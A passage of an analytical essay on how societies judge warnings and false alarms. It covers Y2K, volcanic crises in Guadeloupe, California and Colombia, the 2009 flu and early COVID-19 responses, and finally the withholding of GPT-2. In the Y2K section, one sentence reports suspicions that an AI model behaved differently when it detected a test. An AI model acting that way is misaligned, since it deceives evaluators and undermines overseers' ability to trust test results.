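### Why low spenders may have fared well

The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered the argument about low spenders by pointing out that countries which depended more on computers spent more on repairing them, and that late starters paid less for the same work. Repairs cost $1–2 per line of code in 1996, and automatic tools later reduced this to a few cents. Early starters had also found that serious equipment faults occurred in only a few situations, so others did not have to repeat the search.

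Some countries that seemed to have done nothing had done a good deal. Goodwin reports that Italian government departments and businesses spent billions, and that the £1.6 million critics gave as the government's total covered only its coordination office. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites. Software makers issued corrected versions of their products worldwide, which *The Conversation* credits with protecting people who had not prepared. Other organisations set their clocks back or switched to manual processes, which kept them running but left the fault in place.

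Quiggin considered several of these explanations and was unconvinced. He pointed out that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries with older machines should have had more faulty code. He also argued that if late repairs were cheap and effective, Australia could have waited too. However, not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to build the tools and test the equipment first. His objection is stronger for the many smaller organisations that could have let banks and power companies go first.

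The Center's index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. It already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, so a difference in the number of computers cannot explain the gap. Cheaper tools and unrecorded spending may account for much of it, but Bulgaria probably also did less repair work.

### What the comparison can show

A fair test would compare two groups with the same systems, only one of which had made repairs, and count every failure in both. The difference would be the benefit of the repairs. Comparisons between countries or firms fall well short of this:

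- *Different exposure.* In the Australian survey, 44% of businesses planned no Y2K work, and 86% of those had either no computer or a single stand-alone one. Their quiet January says very little about what would have happened to an unprepared bank.
- *Shared protection.* A firm that did nothing may have run software that its supplier had already corrected.
- *Hidden repairs.* Work paid for from ordinary budgets, or done in the last weeks of 1999, could make a country look less prepared than it was.
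- *Hidden failures.* Organisations had little reason to publicise their problems. Australia, Britain and 30 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

Differences in exposure, shared protection and hidden repairs all tend to make the repairs look less useful than they were. Hidden failures could make them look more or less useful than they were, depending on who concealed more.

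Italy also repaired its critical systems, so comparing it with Australia mainly tests whether Australia's extra work on less important systems was worthwhile, not whether the repairs as a whole were. The evidence on that narrower question favours Quiggin. He quotes the final report of the council that coordinated the American effort. The council reported that over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the date change. The public had noticed almost none of them, and the council concluded that most could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone.

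The fear that chips embedded in machinery would fail was mostly a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 reduced the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The fear about large payroll, billing and stock systems was much better founded, because programmers could find the faulty calculations in the code. Y2K was therefore partly a danger that people averted by acting and partly a false alarm. Checking every minor device was disproportionate.

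Quiggin's later view is close to this. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, he still calls the general effort excessive. In a reply to readers, he recalls official advice to check even microwave ovens, but agrees that the work was a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates.

### Why prevention looks like a false alarm

A bank that had repaired its systems would have had a quiet New Year whether or not the danger was real, so the quiet was almost no evidence either way. A quiet New Year would have been stronger evidence at an organisation that relied heavily on old software and had not repaired it, but few such cases were well documented.

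Many people nevertheless took the quiet rollover as proof that the threat had been exaggerated. In a survey from 2000 that Quiggin cites, 63% of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Officials drew the opposite conclusion and declared their programmes a success.

It was possible to get better evidence, because software allows an experiment that is impossible with a flu pandemic. An organisation can copy its unrepaired system, set the clock to 2000 and see what happens. Hall (2000) reports in *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* that one reader who wrote to *Scientific American* did something similar at home, leaving one old computer as it was and upgrading the others. Two of the old machine's main programs failed at midnight, while the upgraded machines seemed to work normally.

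A test of one home computer proves little, but the same test on a random sample of systems from banks, hospitals and power companies could have settled much of the dispute. It would have shown how many systems stopped, how many merely printed the wrong date and how long each took to fix. If investigators had also known what each repair cost and what the failure would have cost, they could have separated the repairs that prevented serious harm from those that could have waited.

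Organisations ran many such tests, but nobody appears to have gathered the results for an evaluation of this kind. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. The American council's report was about 30 pages long and mostly covered the council's own activities. Both came from bodies that had run or promoted the repairs.

Other averted dangers can also leave evidence that they existed, such as a program that fails a test, but people have to record it before they remove the danger. A thorough search that finds no fault suggests a false alarm.

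### A known date and a testable fault

Y2K had a fixed date. The Australian Treasury observed in 1999 that firms knew exactly when the trouble would come and could plan for it. The date also set a time to check the predictions and stop spending, and many repair programmes closed within months of it. Most warnings about AI don't come with a date, so a year without incident does not refute them and there is no obvious time to lift a precaution.

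Programmers could also test for the fault in advance. Brown and Campbell describe it as a technological error "that can be tested and corrected". A payroll program behaves the same way in 2000 as when a tester sets its clock to 2000. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, as the UK AI Security Institute's investigators suspected in 2026. Even when a test reveals bad behaviour, developers have no fix as dependable as adding two digits to a date.

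## Volcano warnings in Guadeloupe, California and Colombia, 1976 to 1985

Earthquakes, swelling ground and escaping gas often precede a volcanic eruption, but they also occur without one. Volcanologists have no known date to prepare for and no fault they can test in advance. Between 1976 and 1985, officials in three places had to decide how to respond to such signs. They evacuated a whole district in Guadeloupe and issued a notice in California. In Colombia, they did not evacuate a town that lay in the path of a mudflow.

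### La Soufrière, Guadeloupe

La Soufrière stands above Basse-Terre, the administrative capital of Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a detailed timeline of the crisis. For two decades, instruments had recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month under the volcano. The number began rising in July 1975 and reached 607 in March 1976. On 8 July 1976, an explosion of steam and ash darkened the area for 20 minutes, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Nearly all were home within two weeks.

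The danger depended on whether magma was rising. Steam explosions, which occur when underground heat boils groundwater, mostly threaten people close to the vent. Rising magma could cause an eruption like that of Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which killed about 28,000 people in 1902. In July, Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), saw no sign of magma. He expected clear warning before any large eruption, and left for Ecuador. On 10 August, John Tomblin, an expert from Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, for a combined probability of 12.5%.

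Two days later the volcano vented more ash, and scientists identified fresh volcanic glass in it, which would mean that new magma had reached the surface. On 15 August Tomblin and two French colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect, who represented the French state on the island, ordered everyone out of the danger area. About 73,600 people left between 12 August and that evening, and nobody was hurt. About 2,000 refused to go.

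As in Washington that spring, the estimate of the danger had risen by the time it reached the public. On 16 August the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000, whereas Tomblin's figures had implied a seven in eight chance of no large eruption. The prefect was also under instructions from the French president, who had asked in May for a policy of zero risk. Taken literally, that policy required action at any probability above zero, the same threshold the American health secretary had set for swine flu.

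Tazieff returned on 29 August and again told officials that the risk was low. An explosion injured him at the summit the next day, but he did not change his mind. Claude Allègre, the new director of IPGP, argued for more caution. In October the institute dismissed Tazieff as head of its observatories, and in November the two men argued on television. *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States* (Komorowski, Morin and colleagues, 2017) describes how scientists bypassed the prefect and spoke to the press, while officials demanded one clear answer instead of a range of probabilities. Many islanders saw Tazieff as a hero standing up to the government's experts.

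The volcano produced 26 steam explosions before it fell quiet in March 1977. Nine came after the evacuation ended. It emitted no new magma and killed nobody. The "fresh" glass turned out to be pumice from an eruption in 1530. Hincks and colleagues and Komorowski and colleagues both say the evacuation lasted six months, but the timeline shows four, from 15 August to 15 December. Many people returned sooner. Officials let evacuees into most areas to work by day from 6 September, and only 7,000 people were still in relocation centres by mid-November.

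Hincks and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation cost $342 million, about 60% of the island's annual output. The estimate excludes uninsured belongings and livestock. The evacuation also sped up the decline of Basse-Terre. The authorities had already decided to move its banana port to Pointe-à-Pitre, the island's commercial centre, and Komorowski and colleagues report that many residents still believe the volcano was a pretext for the move.

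Tazieff being right about the magma does not make the evacuation a mistake. In 2007 Hincks and colleagues built a statistical model of the volcano using probabilities from seven volcanologists, then entered the observations from 1976. For 31 August the model gave about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months, and a 50% chance of no eruption at all. They conclude that the decision to evacuate was defensible, but that the more definite opinions on either side were not. However, the experts knew the outcome when they gave their probabilities, and Hincks and colleagues concede that some of these may be too high. The mistaken report of fresh glass also raised the estimated chance of a magmatic eruption, but it is fair to include it when judging the officials, who had the same report.

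The conclusion is the same with Tomblin's lower estimate of 12.5%. At that probability, an evacuation costing $342 million had to be able to prevent about $2.7 billion of harm, eight times its cost. If a large eruption would have killed one in ten of the people in the area, the evacuation was worthwhile as long as a life was valued at more than about $370,000. A shorter evacuation would have had to prevent less harm. The case for keeping people away weakened from 20 September, when Allègre told the prefect that the ash contained no fresh glass after all, but the full return did not come for almost three more months.

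The alarm may not have been false. The more widely accepted explanation is that magma pushed upwards and then stalled, in which case the danger was real and the island was lucky. A rival explanation is that minerals or shifting rock sealed off underground water, which built up pressure without any new magma. Either way, Komorowski and colleagues argue that gas and ash made it necessary to evacuate the areas nearest the volcano and downwind of it.

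### Long Valley, California

Californian officials did not ask anyone to leave Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort at the edge of Long Valley, a crater left by a huge eruption about 760,000 years ago. In May 1980, the month Mount St Helens erupted in Washington state and killed 57 people, four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area. New hot springs appeared and the valley floor began to rise. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the lowest of its three grades of warning. The USGS used a notice when the evidence was too weak to suggest that an event was imminent, a "watch" when a catastrophe might come within months or years, and a "warning" when it could predict the time and place.

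Mammoth Lakes residents first learned of the volcano warning from a headline in the Los Angeles Times. *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022), an opinion piece in the same newspaper, reports that restaurants and hotels put up signs saying geologists were not welcome, and that residents renamed the US Geological Survey the "United States Guessing Survey". Scientists found threatening messages in their cars, and an estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car.

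The article also repeats claims that tourism collapsed, dozens of businesses closed, about 40% of residents left within two years and, according to estate agents, property sales fell by as much as half. Better evidence supports only part of this. *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices*, an economic study published in 1990, found that the notices did not affect the number of recreational visits but did reduce investment, and that homeowners believed their houses had lost value. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (2021) summarises research that found short-term effects on house prices and business activity in all three American volcanic areas studied, with the worst at Long Valley in 1982–83 and 1991–97.

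The notice therefore probably did some harm to the property market in Mammoth Lakes, but nobody can say how much of the decline it caused. The USGS issued it during a national recession, when mortgage rates were above 15%. The earthquakes were also frightening, and another swarm in January 1983 included two of magnitude 5.3. Buyers had reasons to stay away even without the USGS notice. The later recovery doesn't show how much the notice mattered, because the earthquakes had eased and the recession had ended by the time sales picked up.

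It would also be unfair to call the notice a false alarm, since it stated only that a hazard existed. In *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera*, Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues (2002) report that the centre of the valley had risen by about 80 cm since the late 1970s. They infer that roughly 0.3 cubic kilometres of magma had entered the reservoir below, about as much as Mount St Helens erupted in May 1980. But many people took the notice as a prediction, and when no eruption followed they concluded that the scientists had been wrong.

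The agency first responded by replacing its three levels with a single formal "hazard warning" in autumn 1983. The notice for Long Valley lapsed because its category no longer existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* reports that headquarters did not consult the scientists who studied the area, who had been close to raising the notice to a watch that January. Gary Flynn, a local politician, said that he and others had lobbied hard for a change. The agency's director acknowledged the critical letters but denied that they had influenced him. He said that the old scheme, borrowed from weather forecasting, did not suit hazards that nobody can see coming. Meanwhile, the county and state had built a second road out of town as an escape route. Flynn had it signposted as the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop" so that visitors would not ask about volcanoes.

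With only one warning level, scientists had no simple way to describe unrest that was worrying but not urgent. When earthquakes began under Mammoth Mountain in 1989, they developed a five-letter scale with local officials, and the agency adopted it in 1991. The lowest level, E, could be triggered by a single earthquake of about magnitude 3. The officials who had helped design the scale understood this, but journalists reported "E-level volcano alerts", which sounded serious. The letters were used until 1997, so their period of use almost exactly matches the second period of economic damage. Frequent minor alerts may have contributed to that damage, although there was also volcanic unrest in those years.

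In June 1997 the agency replaced the letters with four colours, each tied to measurements and to a response:

- *Green* covers everything from quiet to strong unrest, and means no immediate risk. Scientists telephone local officials as activity rises.
- *Yellow* requires intense unrest, such as a swarm with an earthquake of magnitude 5. The agency sends a team to the area and formally notifies the authorities.
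- *Orange* means that an eruption is likely within hours or days. The main sign is ground moving more than 50 mm a day.
- *Red* means that an eruption has begun.

Under the USGS rules, a higher level also expires unless activity keeps it in force. Yellow lapses after 14 days, and orange drops to yellow after seven. Hill and colleagues decline to attach a probability of eruption to any colour, because nobody recorded what preceded earlier eruptions in the valley. The scheme was soon tested by more than 12,000 small earthquakes in the valley between mid-1997 and January 1998. Activity came close to yellow twice in November, but the condition stayed green and no eruption followed. The USGS later adopted standard alert levels for all its volcano observatories, running from "normal" to "warning".

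### Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-covered volcano in the Andes. Even a modest eruption can melt enough ice to send lahars, which are fast mudflows of volcanic debris, down the surrounding valleys. According to Scientific American's *The Nevado del Ruiz lahars*, one killed 1,000 people in the Lagunillas valley in 1845. By 1985 Armero, a town of 28,700 people, stood at the mouth of the same valley.

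Earthquakes, gas emissions and small steam explosions began at Nevado del Ruiz in November 1984, a year before the eruption. Scientists installed seismographs there during the following spring and summer, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991). In October 1985 geologists presented a hazard map, one of the first in Colombia, that showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows, but most people ignored or misread it.

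The eruption, the deadliest since Mount Pelée's, began at 9:08 p.m. on 13 November. When ash started to fall on Armero, one resident went to church for advice. In PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*, she recalls that the priest told her to enjoy a beautiful show that she would never see again. The lahars moved at about 30 km an hour and took about two and a half hours to reach the town, where most people were still at home. *Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia*, a USGS account, reports that more than 23,000 people died, including three-quarters of Armero's inhabitants.

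*The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, by the American geologist Voight (1990), traces the decisions made that year. Officials remained sceptical for months and prepared in earnest only after a steam explosion on 11 September. Voight judges that the government acted responsibly on the whole, but was unwilling to accept the economic or political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Scientists had correctly foreseen the hazard but could not promise a reliable last-minute warning. Voight thinks every death in Armero could have been avoided, and he blames the catastrophe on accumulated human error, including indecision, rather than on bad luck or an exceptionally violent eruption.

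Officials who rejected an early evacuation were relying on a late one. A late evacuation can be a sensible plan, but it requires round-the-clock monitoring of the volcano, a way to reach every household at night, residents who already know where to go, and an official prepared to give the order on uncertain evidence. Armero had a map and two and a half hours to evacuate, but they were of little use without these other measures.

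Only testimony or documents in which Colombian officials mention Guadeloupe or Mammoth Lakes could show that those cases made them hesitate. Voight's explanation does not depend on such an influence, because officials could see that evacuating a town is expensive without those examples. According to Komorowski and colleagues, lessons from Guadeloupe improved the handling of later volcanic crises, notably on the Caribbean island of St Vincent in 1979.

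### Cost, lead time and who pays

The cost of an evacuation depends heavily on how long it lasts. The Guadeloupe evacuation cost roughly $40 per person per day, averaged over 73,600 people and four months. At that rate, evacuating Armero for one night would have cost about $1.1 million. A hundred needless nights would have cost $110 million, or around $5,000 for each person who died there. The comparison is crude, since prices differed and people might have stopped leaving long before the hundredth night. Even so, Colombian officials could have ordered many short, needless evacuations before the expense approached the harm done by not evacuating.

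Short evacuations are possible only when people can leave quickly. On 15 August 1976, the last 40,000 evacuees in Guadeloupe took about 12 hours to leave, mostly in daylight and under a plan the prefect had published in April. A town that needs 12 hours cannot wait for a sign that comes two and a half hours before the mud arrives. Its officials must act earlier, on weaker evidence, and accept more false alarms. Marked routes and drills reduce the time needed to leave, and therefore the number of false alarms.

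The people who made the decisions in these three places did not bear most of the consequences. Evacuees in Guadeloupe lost wages, animals and uninsured possessions. In Mammoth Lakes, property owners and businesses lost money and had little prospect of recovering it from the government. The USGS procedures for hazard warnings, published in 1977, quote a law that protects federal agencies from claims over issuing a warning or failing to issue one. In the swine flu campaign, by contrast, Congress made the government liable for the vaccine's side effects. Officials in Colombia avoided the expense of a false alarm, but the residents of Armero were left with the risk, which they had not chosen, that the volcano would erupt before they were evacuated.

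In July 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe arranged payments to farmers whose land the ash had damaged. Covering evacuees' losses in the same way would have shifted more of the evacuation's cost to the state that ordered it, without reducing the total. People who expect to be repaid have less reason to stay behind or to resent the scientists afterwards. But having to pay compensation also gives officials more reason to delay ordering an evacuation, as well as to end it promptly.

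## The 2009 flu pandemic and the first weeks of COVID-19

Different officials dealt with the volcanoes in Guadeloupe and Colombia, but the WHO raised the alarm about new viruses in both 2009 and 2020, under the same legal rules. Critics called the first alarm exaggerated, and most governments did little about the second for more than a month.

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO and allow its director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The version adopted in 2005 came into force in 2007. The first emergency declared under it was for a new H1N1 flu virus, again known as swine flu, that appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009.

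### A scale that measured spread

The WHO also had a separate six-phase scale for flu. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was causing outbreaks in whole communities. Phase 5 meant that this was happening in at least two countries in one region of the world, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant that the virus had taken hold in a second region too. None of the phases depended on how ill people became. Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the study of the 1976 campaign, saw this as a weakness. In *Swine flu of 1976*, a 2009 interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, he compared the phases with the hurricane scale, which is based on wind speed. He thought a pandemic scale should ideally combine the likelihood of a pandemic with its expected size and severity.

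Nine countries had reported infections by 29 April, and 74 had by 11 June, when the WHO declared phase 6 on its pandemic scale.

That declaration also triggered spending, because several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The purchases therefore depended on how far the virus had spread, although their value depended largely on how severe it was. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, quotes Klaus Stöhr, who ran the WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, as recalling that the plans had always assumed a severe event. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, a review of the research on such planning, also describes national plans that were built for a severe crisis and were hard to scale down.

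Some countries ordered two doses for each person, as manufacturers had advised. A government that did so would have half its vaccine left over if one dose turned out to be enough, and more if people declined it. Several countries ended up with large surpluses. The WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 poorer countries, but disputes over liability and a shortage of storage slowed the deliveries.

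### The accusation of exaggeration and the reply

In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), tabled a motion entitled "Faked pandemics". Paul Flynn, a British politician, carried out the resulting inquiry into the response to the 2009 flu pandemic. The Assembly, made up of members of 47 national parliaments, endorsed his conclusions on 24 June 2010. Announcing the vote, PACE (2010) complained of a "waste of large sums of public money" and "unjustified scares", and said the WHO had vastly overrated the danger.

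By then the WHO had asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by Fineberg, to review its performance. In its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee rejected the most serious charges and accepted several lesser ones.

The committee's main defence was that nobody knew in mid-2009 how severe the pandemic would be, and that countries had to order vaccine before they could find out. Early reports from Mexico were alarming. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital there between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August an advisory council to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States.

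The Mexican figures were good evidence that the virus could kill, particularly young people, but poor evidence of how often it did. About 2.7% of the hospital patients became critically ill and died. Without knowing how many people had caught the virus and stayed at home, doctors could not use that figure to calculate a death rate for everyone infected. The figures were consistent with either a severe pandemic or a fairly mild one, so they justified some precautions against a severe one. Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, likewise argue for judging decisions by what people knew at the time. That standard is right, although both worked for health authorities and so had an interest in it.

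Flynn also accused the WHO of lowering its threshold for declaring a pandemic. Before 4 May 2009, the WHO's website described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Afterwards, the description allowed for a mild one. The WHO insisted that its formal definition had never included severity, and the review committee agreed. But the committee also criticised the WHO for changing its web pages without notice or explanation, which made a correction look like a secret change of policy. The WHO's reply is convincing about the formal rules, but ordinary readers of the website had good reason to think that "pandemic" meant a catastrophe.

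Flynn also suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. The WHO kept the names of its emergency committee secret until the pandemic was over, then disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had not considered any of these conflicts serious enough to exclude anyone. The secrecy made Flynn's suspicion reasonable, but nobody produced direct evidence for it, and the reviewers, who had access to internal documents, found no evidence of commercial influence. They added that the WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which would be odd if it had been rushing to trigger contracts.

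The defence is weaker for the months that followed. Stöhr thought the WHO had failed to learn from the southern hemisphere, where the flu season came in the middle of 2009. The organisation kept its highest alert in place until 10 August 2010. Keiji Fukuda, its special adviser on pandemic flu, told Flynn's inquiry that he would rather have a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. That is a good reason to order vaccine early, but it does not justify keeping the official description of the danger the same once better evidence arrives. The review committee itself criticised the WHO for never describing severity in a consistent, understandable way.

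### Whether 2009 was a false alarm

By 25 April 2010, countries had reported 17,919 laboratory-confirmed deaths. This count is far too low, because many people who die of flu are never tested. The review committee noted that the midpoint of the American scenario, 60,000 deaths, was five times the number estimated after the pandemic. That implies about 12,000 deaths in the United States, which had less than 5% of the world's population. If people everywhere had died at the American rate, the pandemic would have killed about 270,000, or 15 times the confirmed count. This is only a rough estimate, since other countries had younger populations and many had worse hospitals.

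The dead were also unusually young. In the United States, 87% were under 65. Compared with an ordinary flu season, the risk of death was seven times as high for children and 12 times as high for working-age adults.

In 2009 the WHO warned of a pandemic and one occurred, so the warning was not a false alarm, unlike in 1976, when the virus disappeared. The better criticism is that parts of the response were disproportionate. National vaccination campaigns ranged from minimal to extensive, and the criticism applies most to governments whose contracts committed them to buying vaccine for everyone before they knew how severe the disease was.

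### From Wuhan to a pandemic, December 2019 to March 2020

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the WHO's member states had requested, reconstructs the early weeks of the next pandemic from documents and interviews. The main events were:

| Date | Signal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December | A pneumonia patient in Wuhan, China, does not respond to the usual treatment | Doctors send a sample to a private laboratory |
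| 30–31 December | Wuhan reports 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia | The city alerts its hospitals, and the WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
| 5 January | China has reported 44 cases | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11–13 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome, and Thailand confirms a case | Some places are already screening travellers |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus passes between people | A WHO team visits Wuhan |
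| 22–23 January | China reports 830 cases and 25 deaths | Wuhan locks down, but the WHO's emergency committee is split on declaring an emergency |
| 30 January | 18 countries outside China have 98 cases | The WHO declares an emergency |
| 4 February | 24 countries outside China have 176 cases | The director-general briefs governments |
| 11 March | 114 countries have 118,000 cases | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

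Doctors had a clue well before 20 January that the virus could spread between people. One woman treated in December had visited the seafood market that investigators first suspected. Her husband and son had not, but their chest scans were similar to hers. The WHO warned that the virus might spread between people, but the panel argues that it should have told governments to assume so until evidence showed otherwise, because new respiratory viruses often spread that way.

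The panel also believes the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. The emergency committee could only advise the director-general to declare one or not, and there was no intermediate level for an outbreak that was worrying but poorly understood. The committee met again a week later, after the director-general had returned from China, and this time recommended a declaration.

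### The lost month

That week mattered less than the five that followed. On 30 January the committee thought countries could still stop the virus if they quickly found and isolated cases, traced contacts and kept people apart. It did not recommend restricting travel. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" because only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response.

The day before the declaration, a Dutch member of parliament asked for an urgent debate on the outbreak, but the majority refused, according to *State Liability for Failure to Control the COVID-19 Epidemic*. On 21 February the WHO warned that the chance to contain the virus was shrinking. Many governments took concerted action only in March, after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic and their own hospitals had begun to fill.

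Yet "pandemic" had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time. The January declaration was the highest alarm that international law provided, as WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) points out. In 2009, a WHO announcement had automatically triggered spending under contracts, and the spending went ahead even though the disease proved fairly mild. The 2020 declaration triggered very little automatically, and each government had to decide for itself what to do.

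The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that most countries waited because they did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less damaging than acting while the consequences of the virus were uncertain. The harm from closing a school or cancelling an event was visible at once, whereas the harm from delay would appear weeks later in hospital admissions.

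The harm from delay can be estimated from how fast an outbreak grows. If infections double every *d* days, taking the same measures *t* days sooner means the outbreak is 2<sup>−*t*/*d*</sup> times as large when they begin. Reported cases outside China rose from 98 to 176 in the five days after the declaration, which implies doubling about every six days. At that rate, acting one week earlier would have made an outbreak 55% smaller when the measures began, and acting four weeks earlier would have made it 96% smaller. If infections doubled every three days, acting one week earlier would have made it 80% smaller.

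These figures rest on generous assumptions. Early case counts mostly reflected who was being tested, usually people with symptoms who had travelled from Wuhan. The calculation also assumes that the measures would have worked as well, and people would have followed them as willingly, before anyone they knew had fallen ill. If a country later relaxed its controls, some of the infections would have been postponed rather than prevented.

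The panel's comparison of 28 countries also supports acting early. Those that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively, such as South Korea, New Zealand and Vietnam, fared much better than those that waited. But the panel chose countries partly because they had the best, median or worst death rates, and knew those results when it assessed their policies. Successful countries also differed in other ways, including how easily they could control their borders. The comparison does not show how many deaths each week of delay caused.

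### Whether earlier scares slowed the response

One explanation for the delay is that officials remembered being accused of overreacting. The Council of Europe's inquiry had predicted something like this. Flynn feared that public confidence in health agencies would collapse, with disastrous results if the next pandemic was worse. The WHO's reluctance to say "pandemic" in early 2020 fits the prediction, because the word had caused trouble in 2009. So does the neglect of preparations in between, when governments failed to carry out most of the recommendations that at least 11 panels and commissions had made after 2009.

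All of this evidence is indirect, because the WHO would also have hesitated if it simply lacked information. *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction*, a study of the WHO's predictions in early 2020, attributes the delay to officials wanting more local data before they judged the risk. The panel adds that the regulations encouraged caution, because they required verification and emphasized what countries should not do more than what they should do.

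*Epidemic Failure* reports a different explanation from several European politicians, who admitted after the first wave that they could never have imagined the situation they faced in early 2020. This suggests they had too little experience of dangerous outbreaks, although saying so could also help them avoid blame.

Differences between countries suggest that memories of 2009 were not the main cause. The 2009 virus reached nearly every country, including those that responded fastest in 2020, so experience of that pandemic alone cannot explain why some responded sooner than others. Experience of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, explains more. The panel found that SARS had a lasting effect on the Asian countries it hit hardest, which set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Memories of 2009 might still have slowed the countries where the vaccine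 purchases became a scandal. To test this, researchers would need to compare those countries with otherwise similar ones, or find officials citing 2009 in meeting records.

The case that 1976 influenced the response in 2020 is even weaker. If the failed American campaign had made health officials generally afraid of raising the alarm, they should have been slower to do so in 2009, since many of them had lived through it. Fineberg thought they had learned the more useful lesson of preparing a vaccine without deciding at the same time to give it to everyone. Officials could also have learned from 1976 that waiting is risky. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) argues that if a pandemic had come that year, the WHO's choice to wait would have kept countries from getting vaccine in time. Memories of earlier scares may have contributed to the delay in 2020, but the evidence for other causes is better.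 Experiments on how people respond after false warnings, discussed later, can show that such an effect is possible but not that it occurred in 2020.

### A higher level of alert

After COVID-19, governments changed the regulations. In June 2024 the WHO's member states agreed to add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing international emergency, and the change took effect on 19 September 2025. The director-general can declare one for an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

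- It is spreading widely within and between several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The second and third conditions fix the main flaw in the 2009 phases, because a virus that spreads everywhere but does not overwhelm hospitals would not qualify. H1N1 would probably have failed this test in most countries by late 2009, but in June a director-general could have cited the Mexican hospital data as evidence of high risk. The words "at high risk" allow an alarm before hospitals fill, but they also allow some false alarms.

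The new level would have been less useful to the committee that split in January 2020. Its members were divided over whether to declare an emergency at all, and the amendments did not change that choice. Governments rejected a proposal for a lower-level "early action alert" to cover outbreaks that did not yet amount to an emergency.

The higher level also does not apply in every country. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments, seven of them because they first needed their parliaments' approval. For Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, the amendments were set to take effect on 19 September 2026, a year later than for most others.

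The WHO distinguished between the two levels in May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), dated 17 May, the director-general declared an international emergency but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. This time he did not wait for the emergency committee, which met two days after the declaration, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

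## Two AI models withheld by their makers: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both companies cited the risk of misuse, and critics accused both of seeking publicity. Health officials in 2009 and 2020 could count cases as a virus spread, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model has to judge the danger before anyone outside has used it. The company can release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall a model's files once it has published them for anyone to download.

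### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, a skill it had learned from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in a matching style for a page or more. It usually needed a few attempts to produce a good sample, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It was anticipating these uses, and cited no case of anyone attempting them with GPT-2. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but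 hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the subject publicly again in six months.

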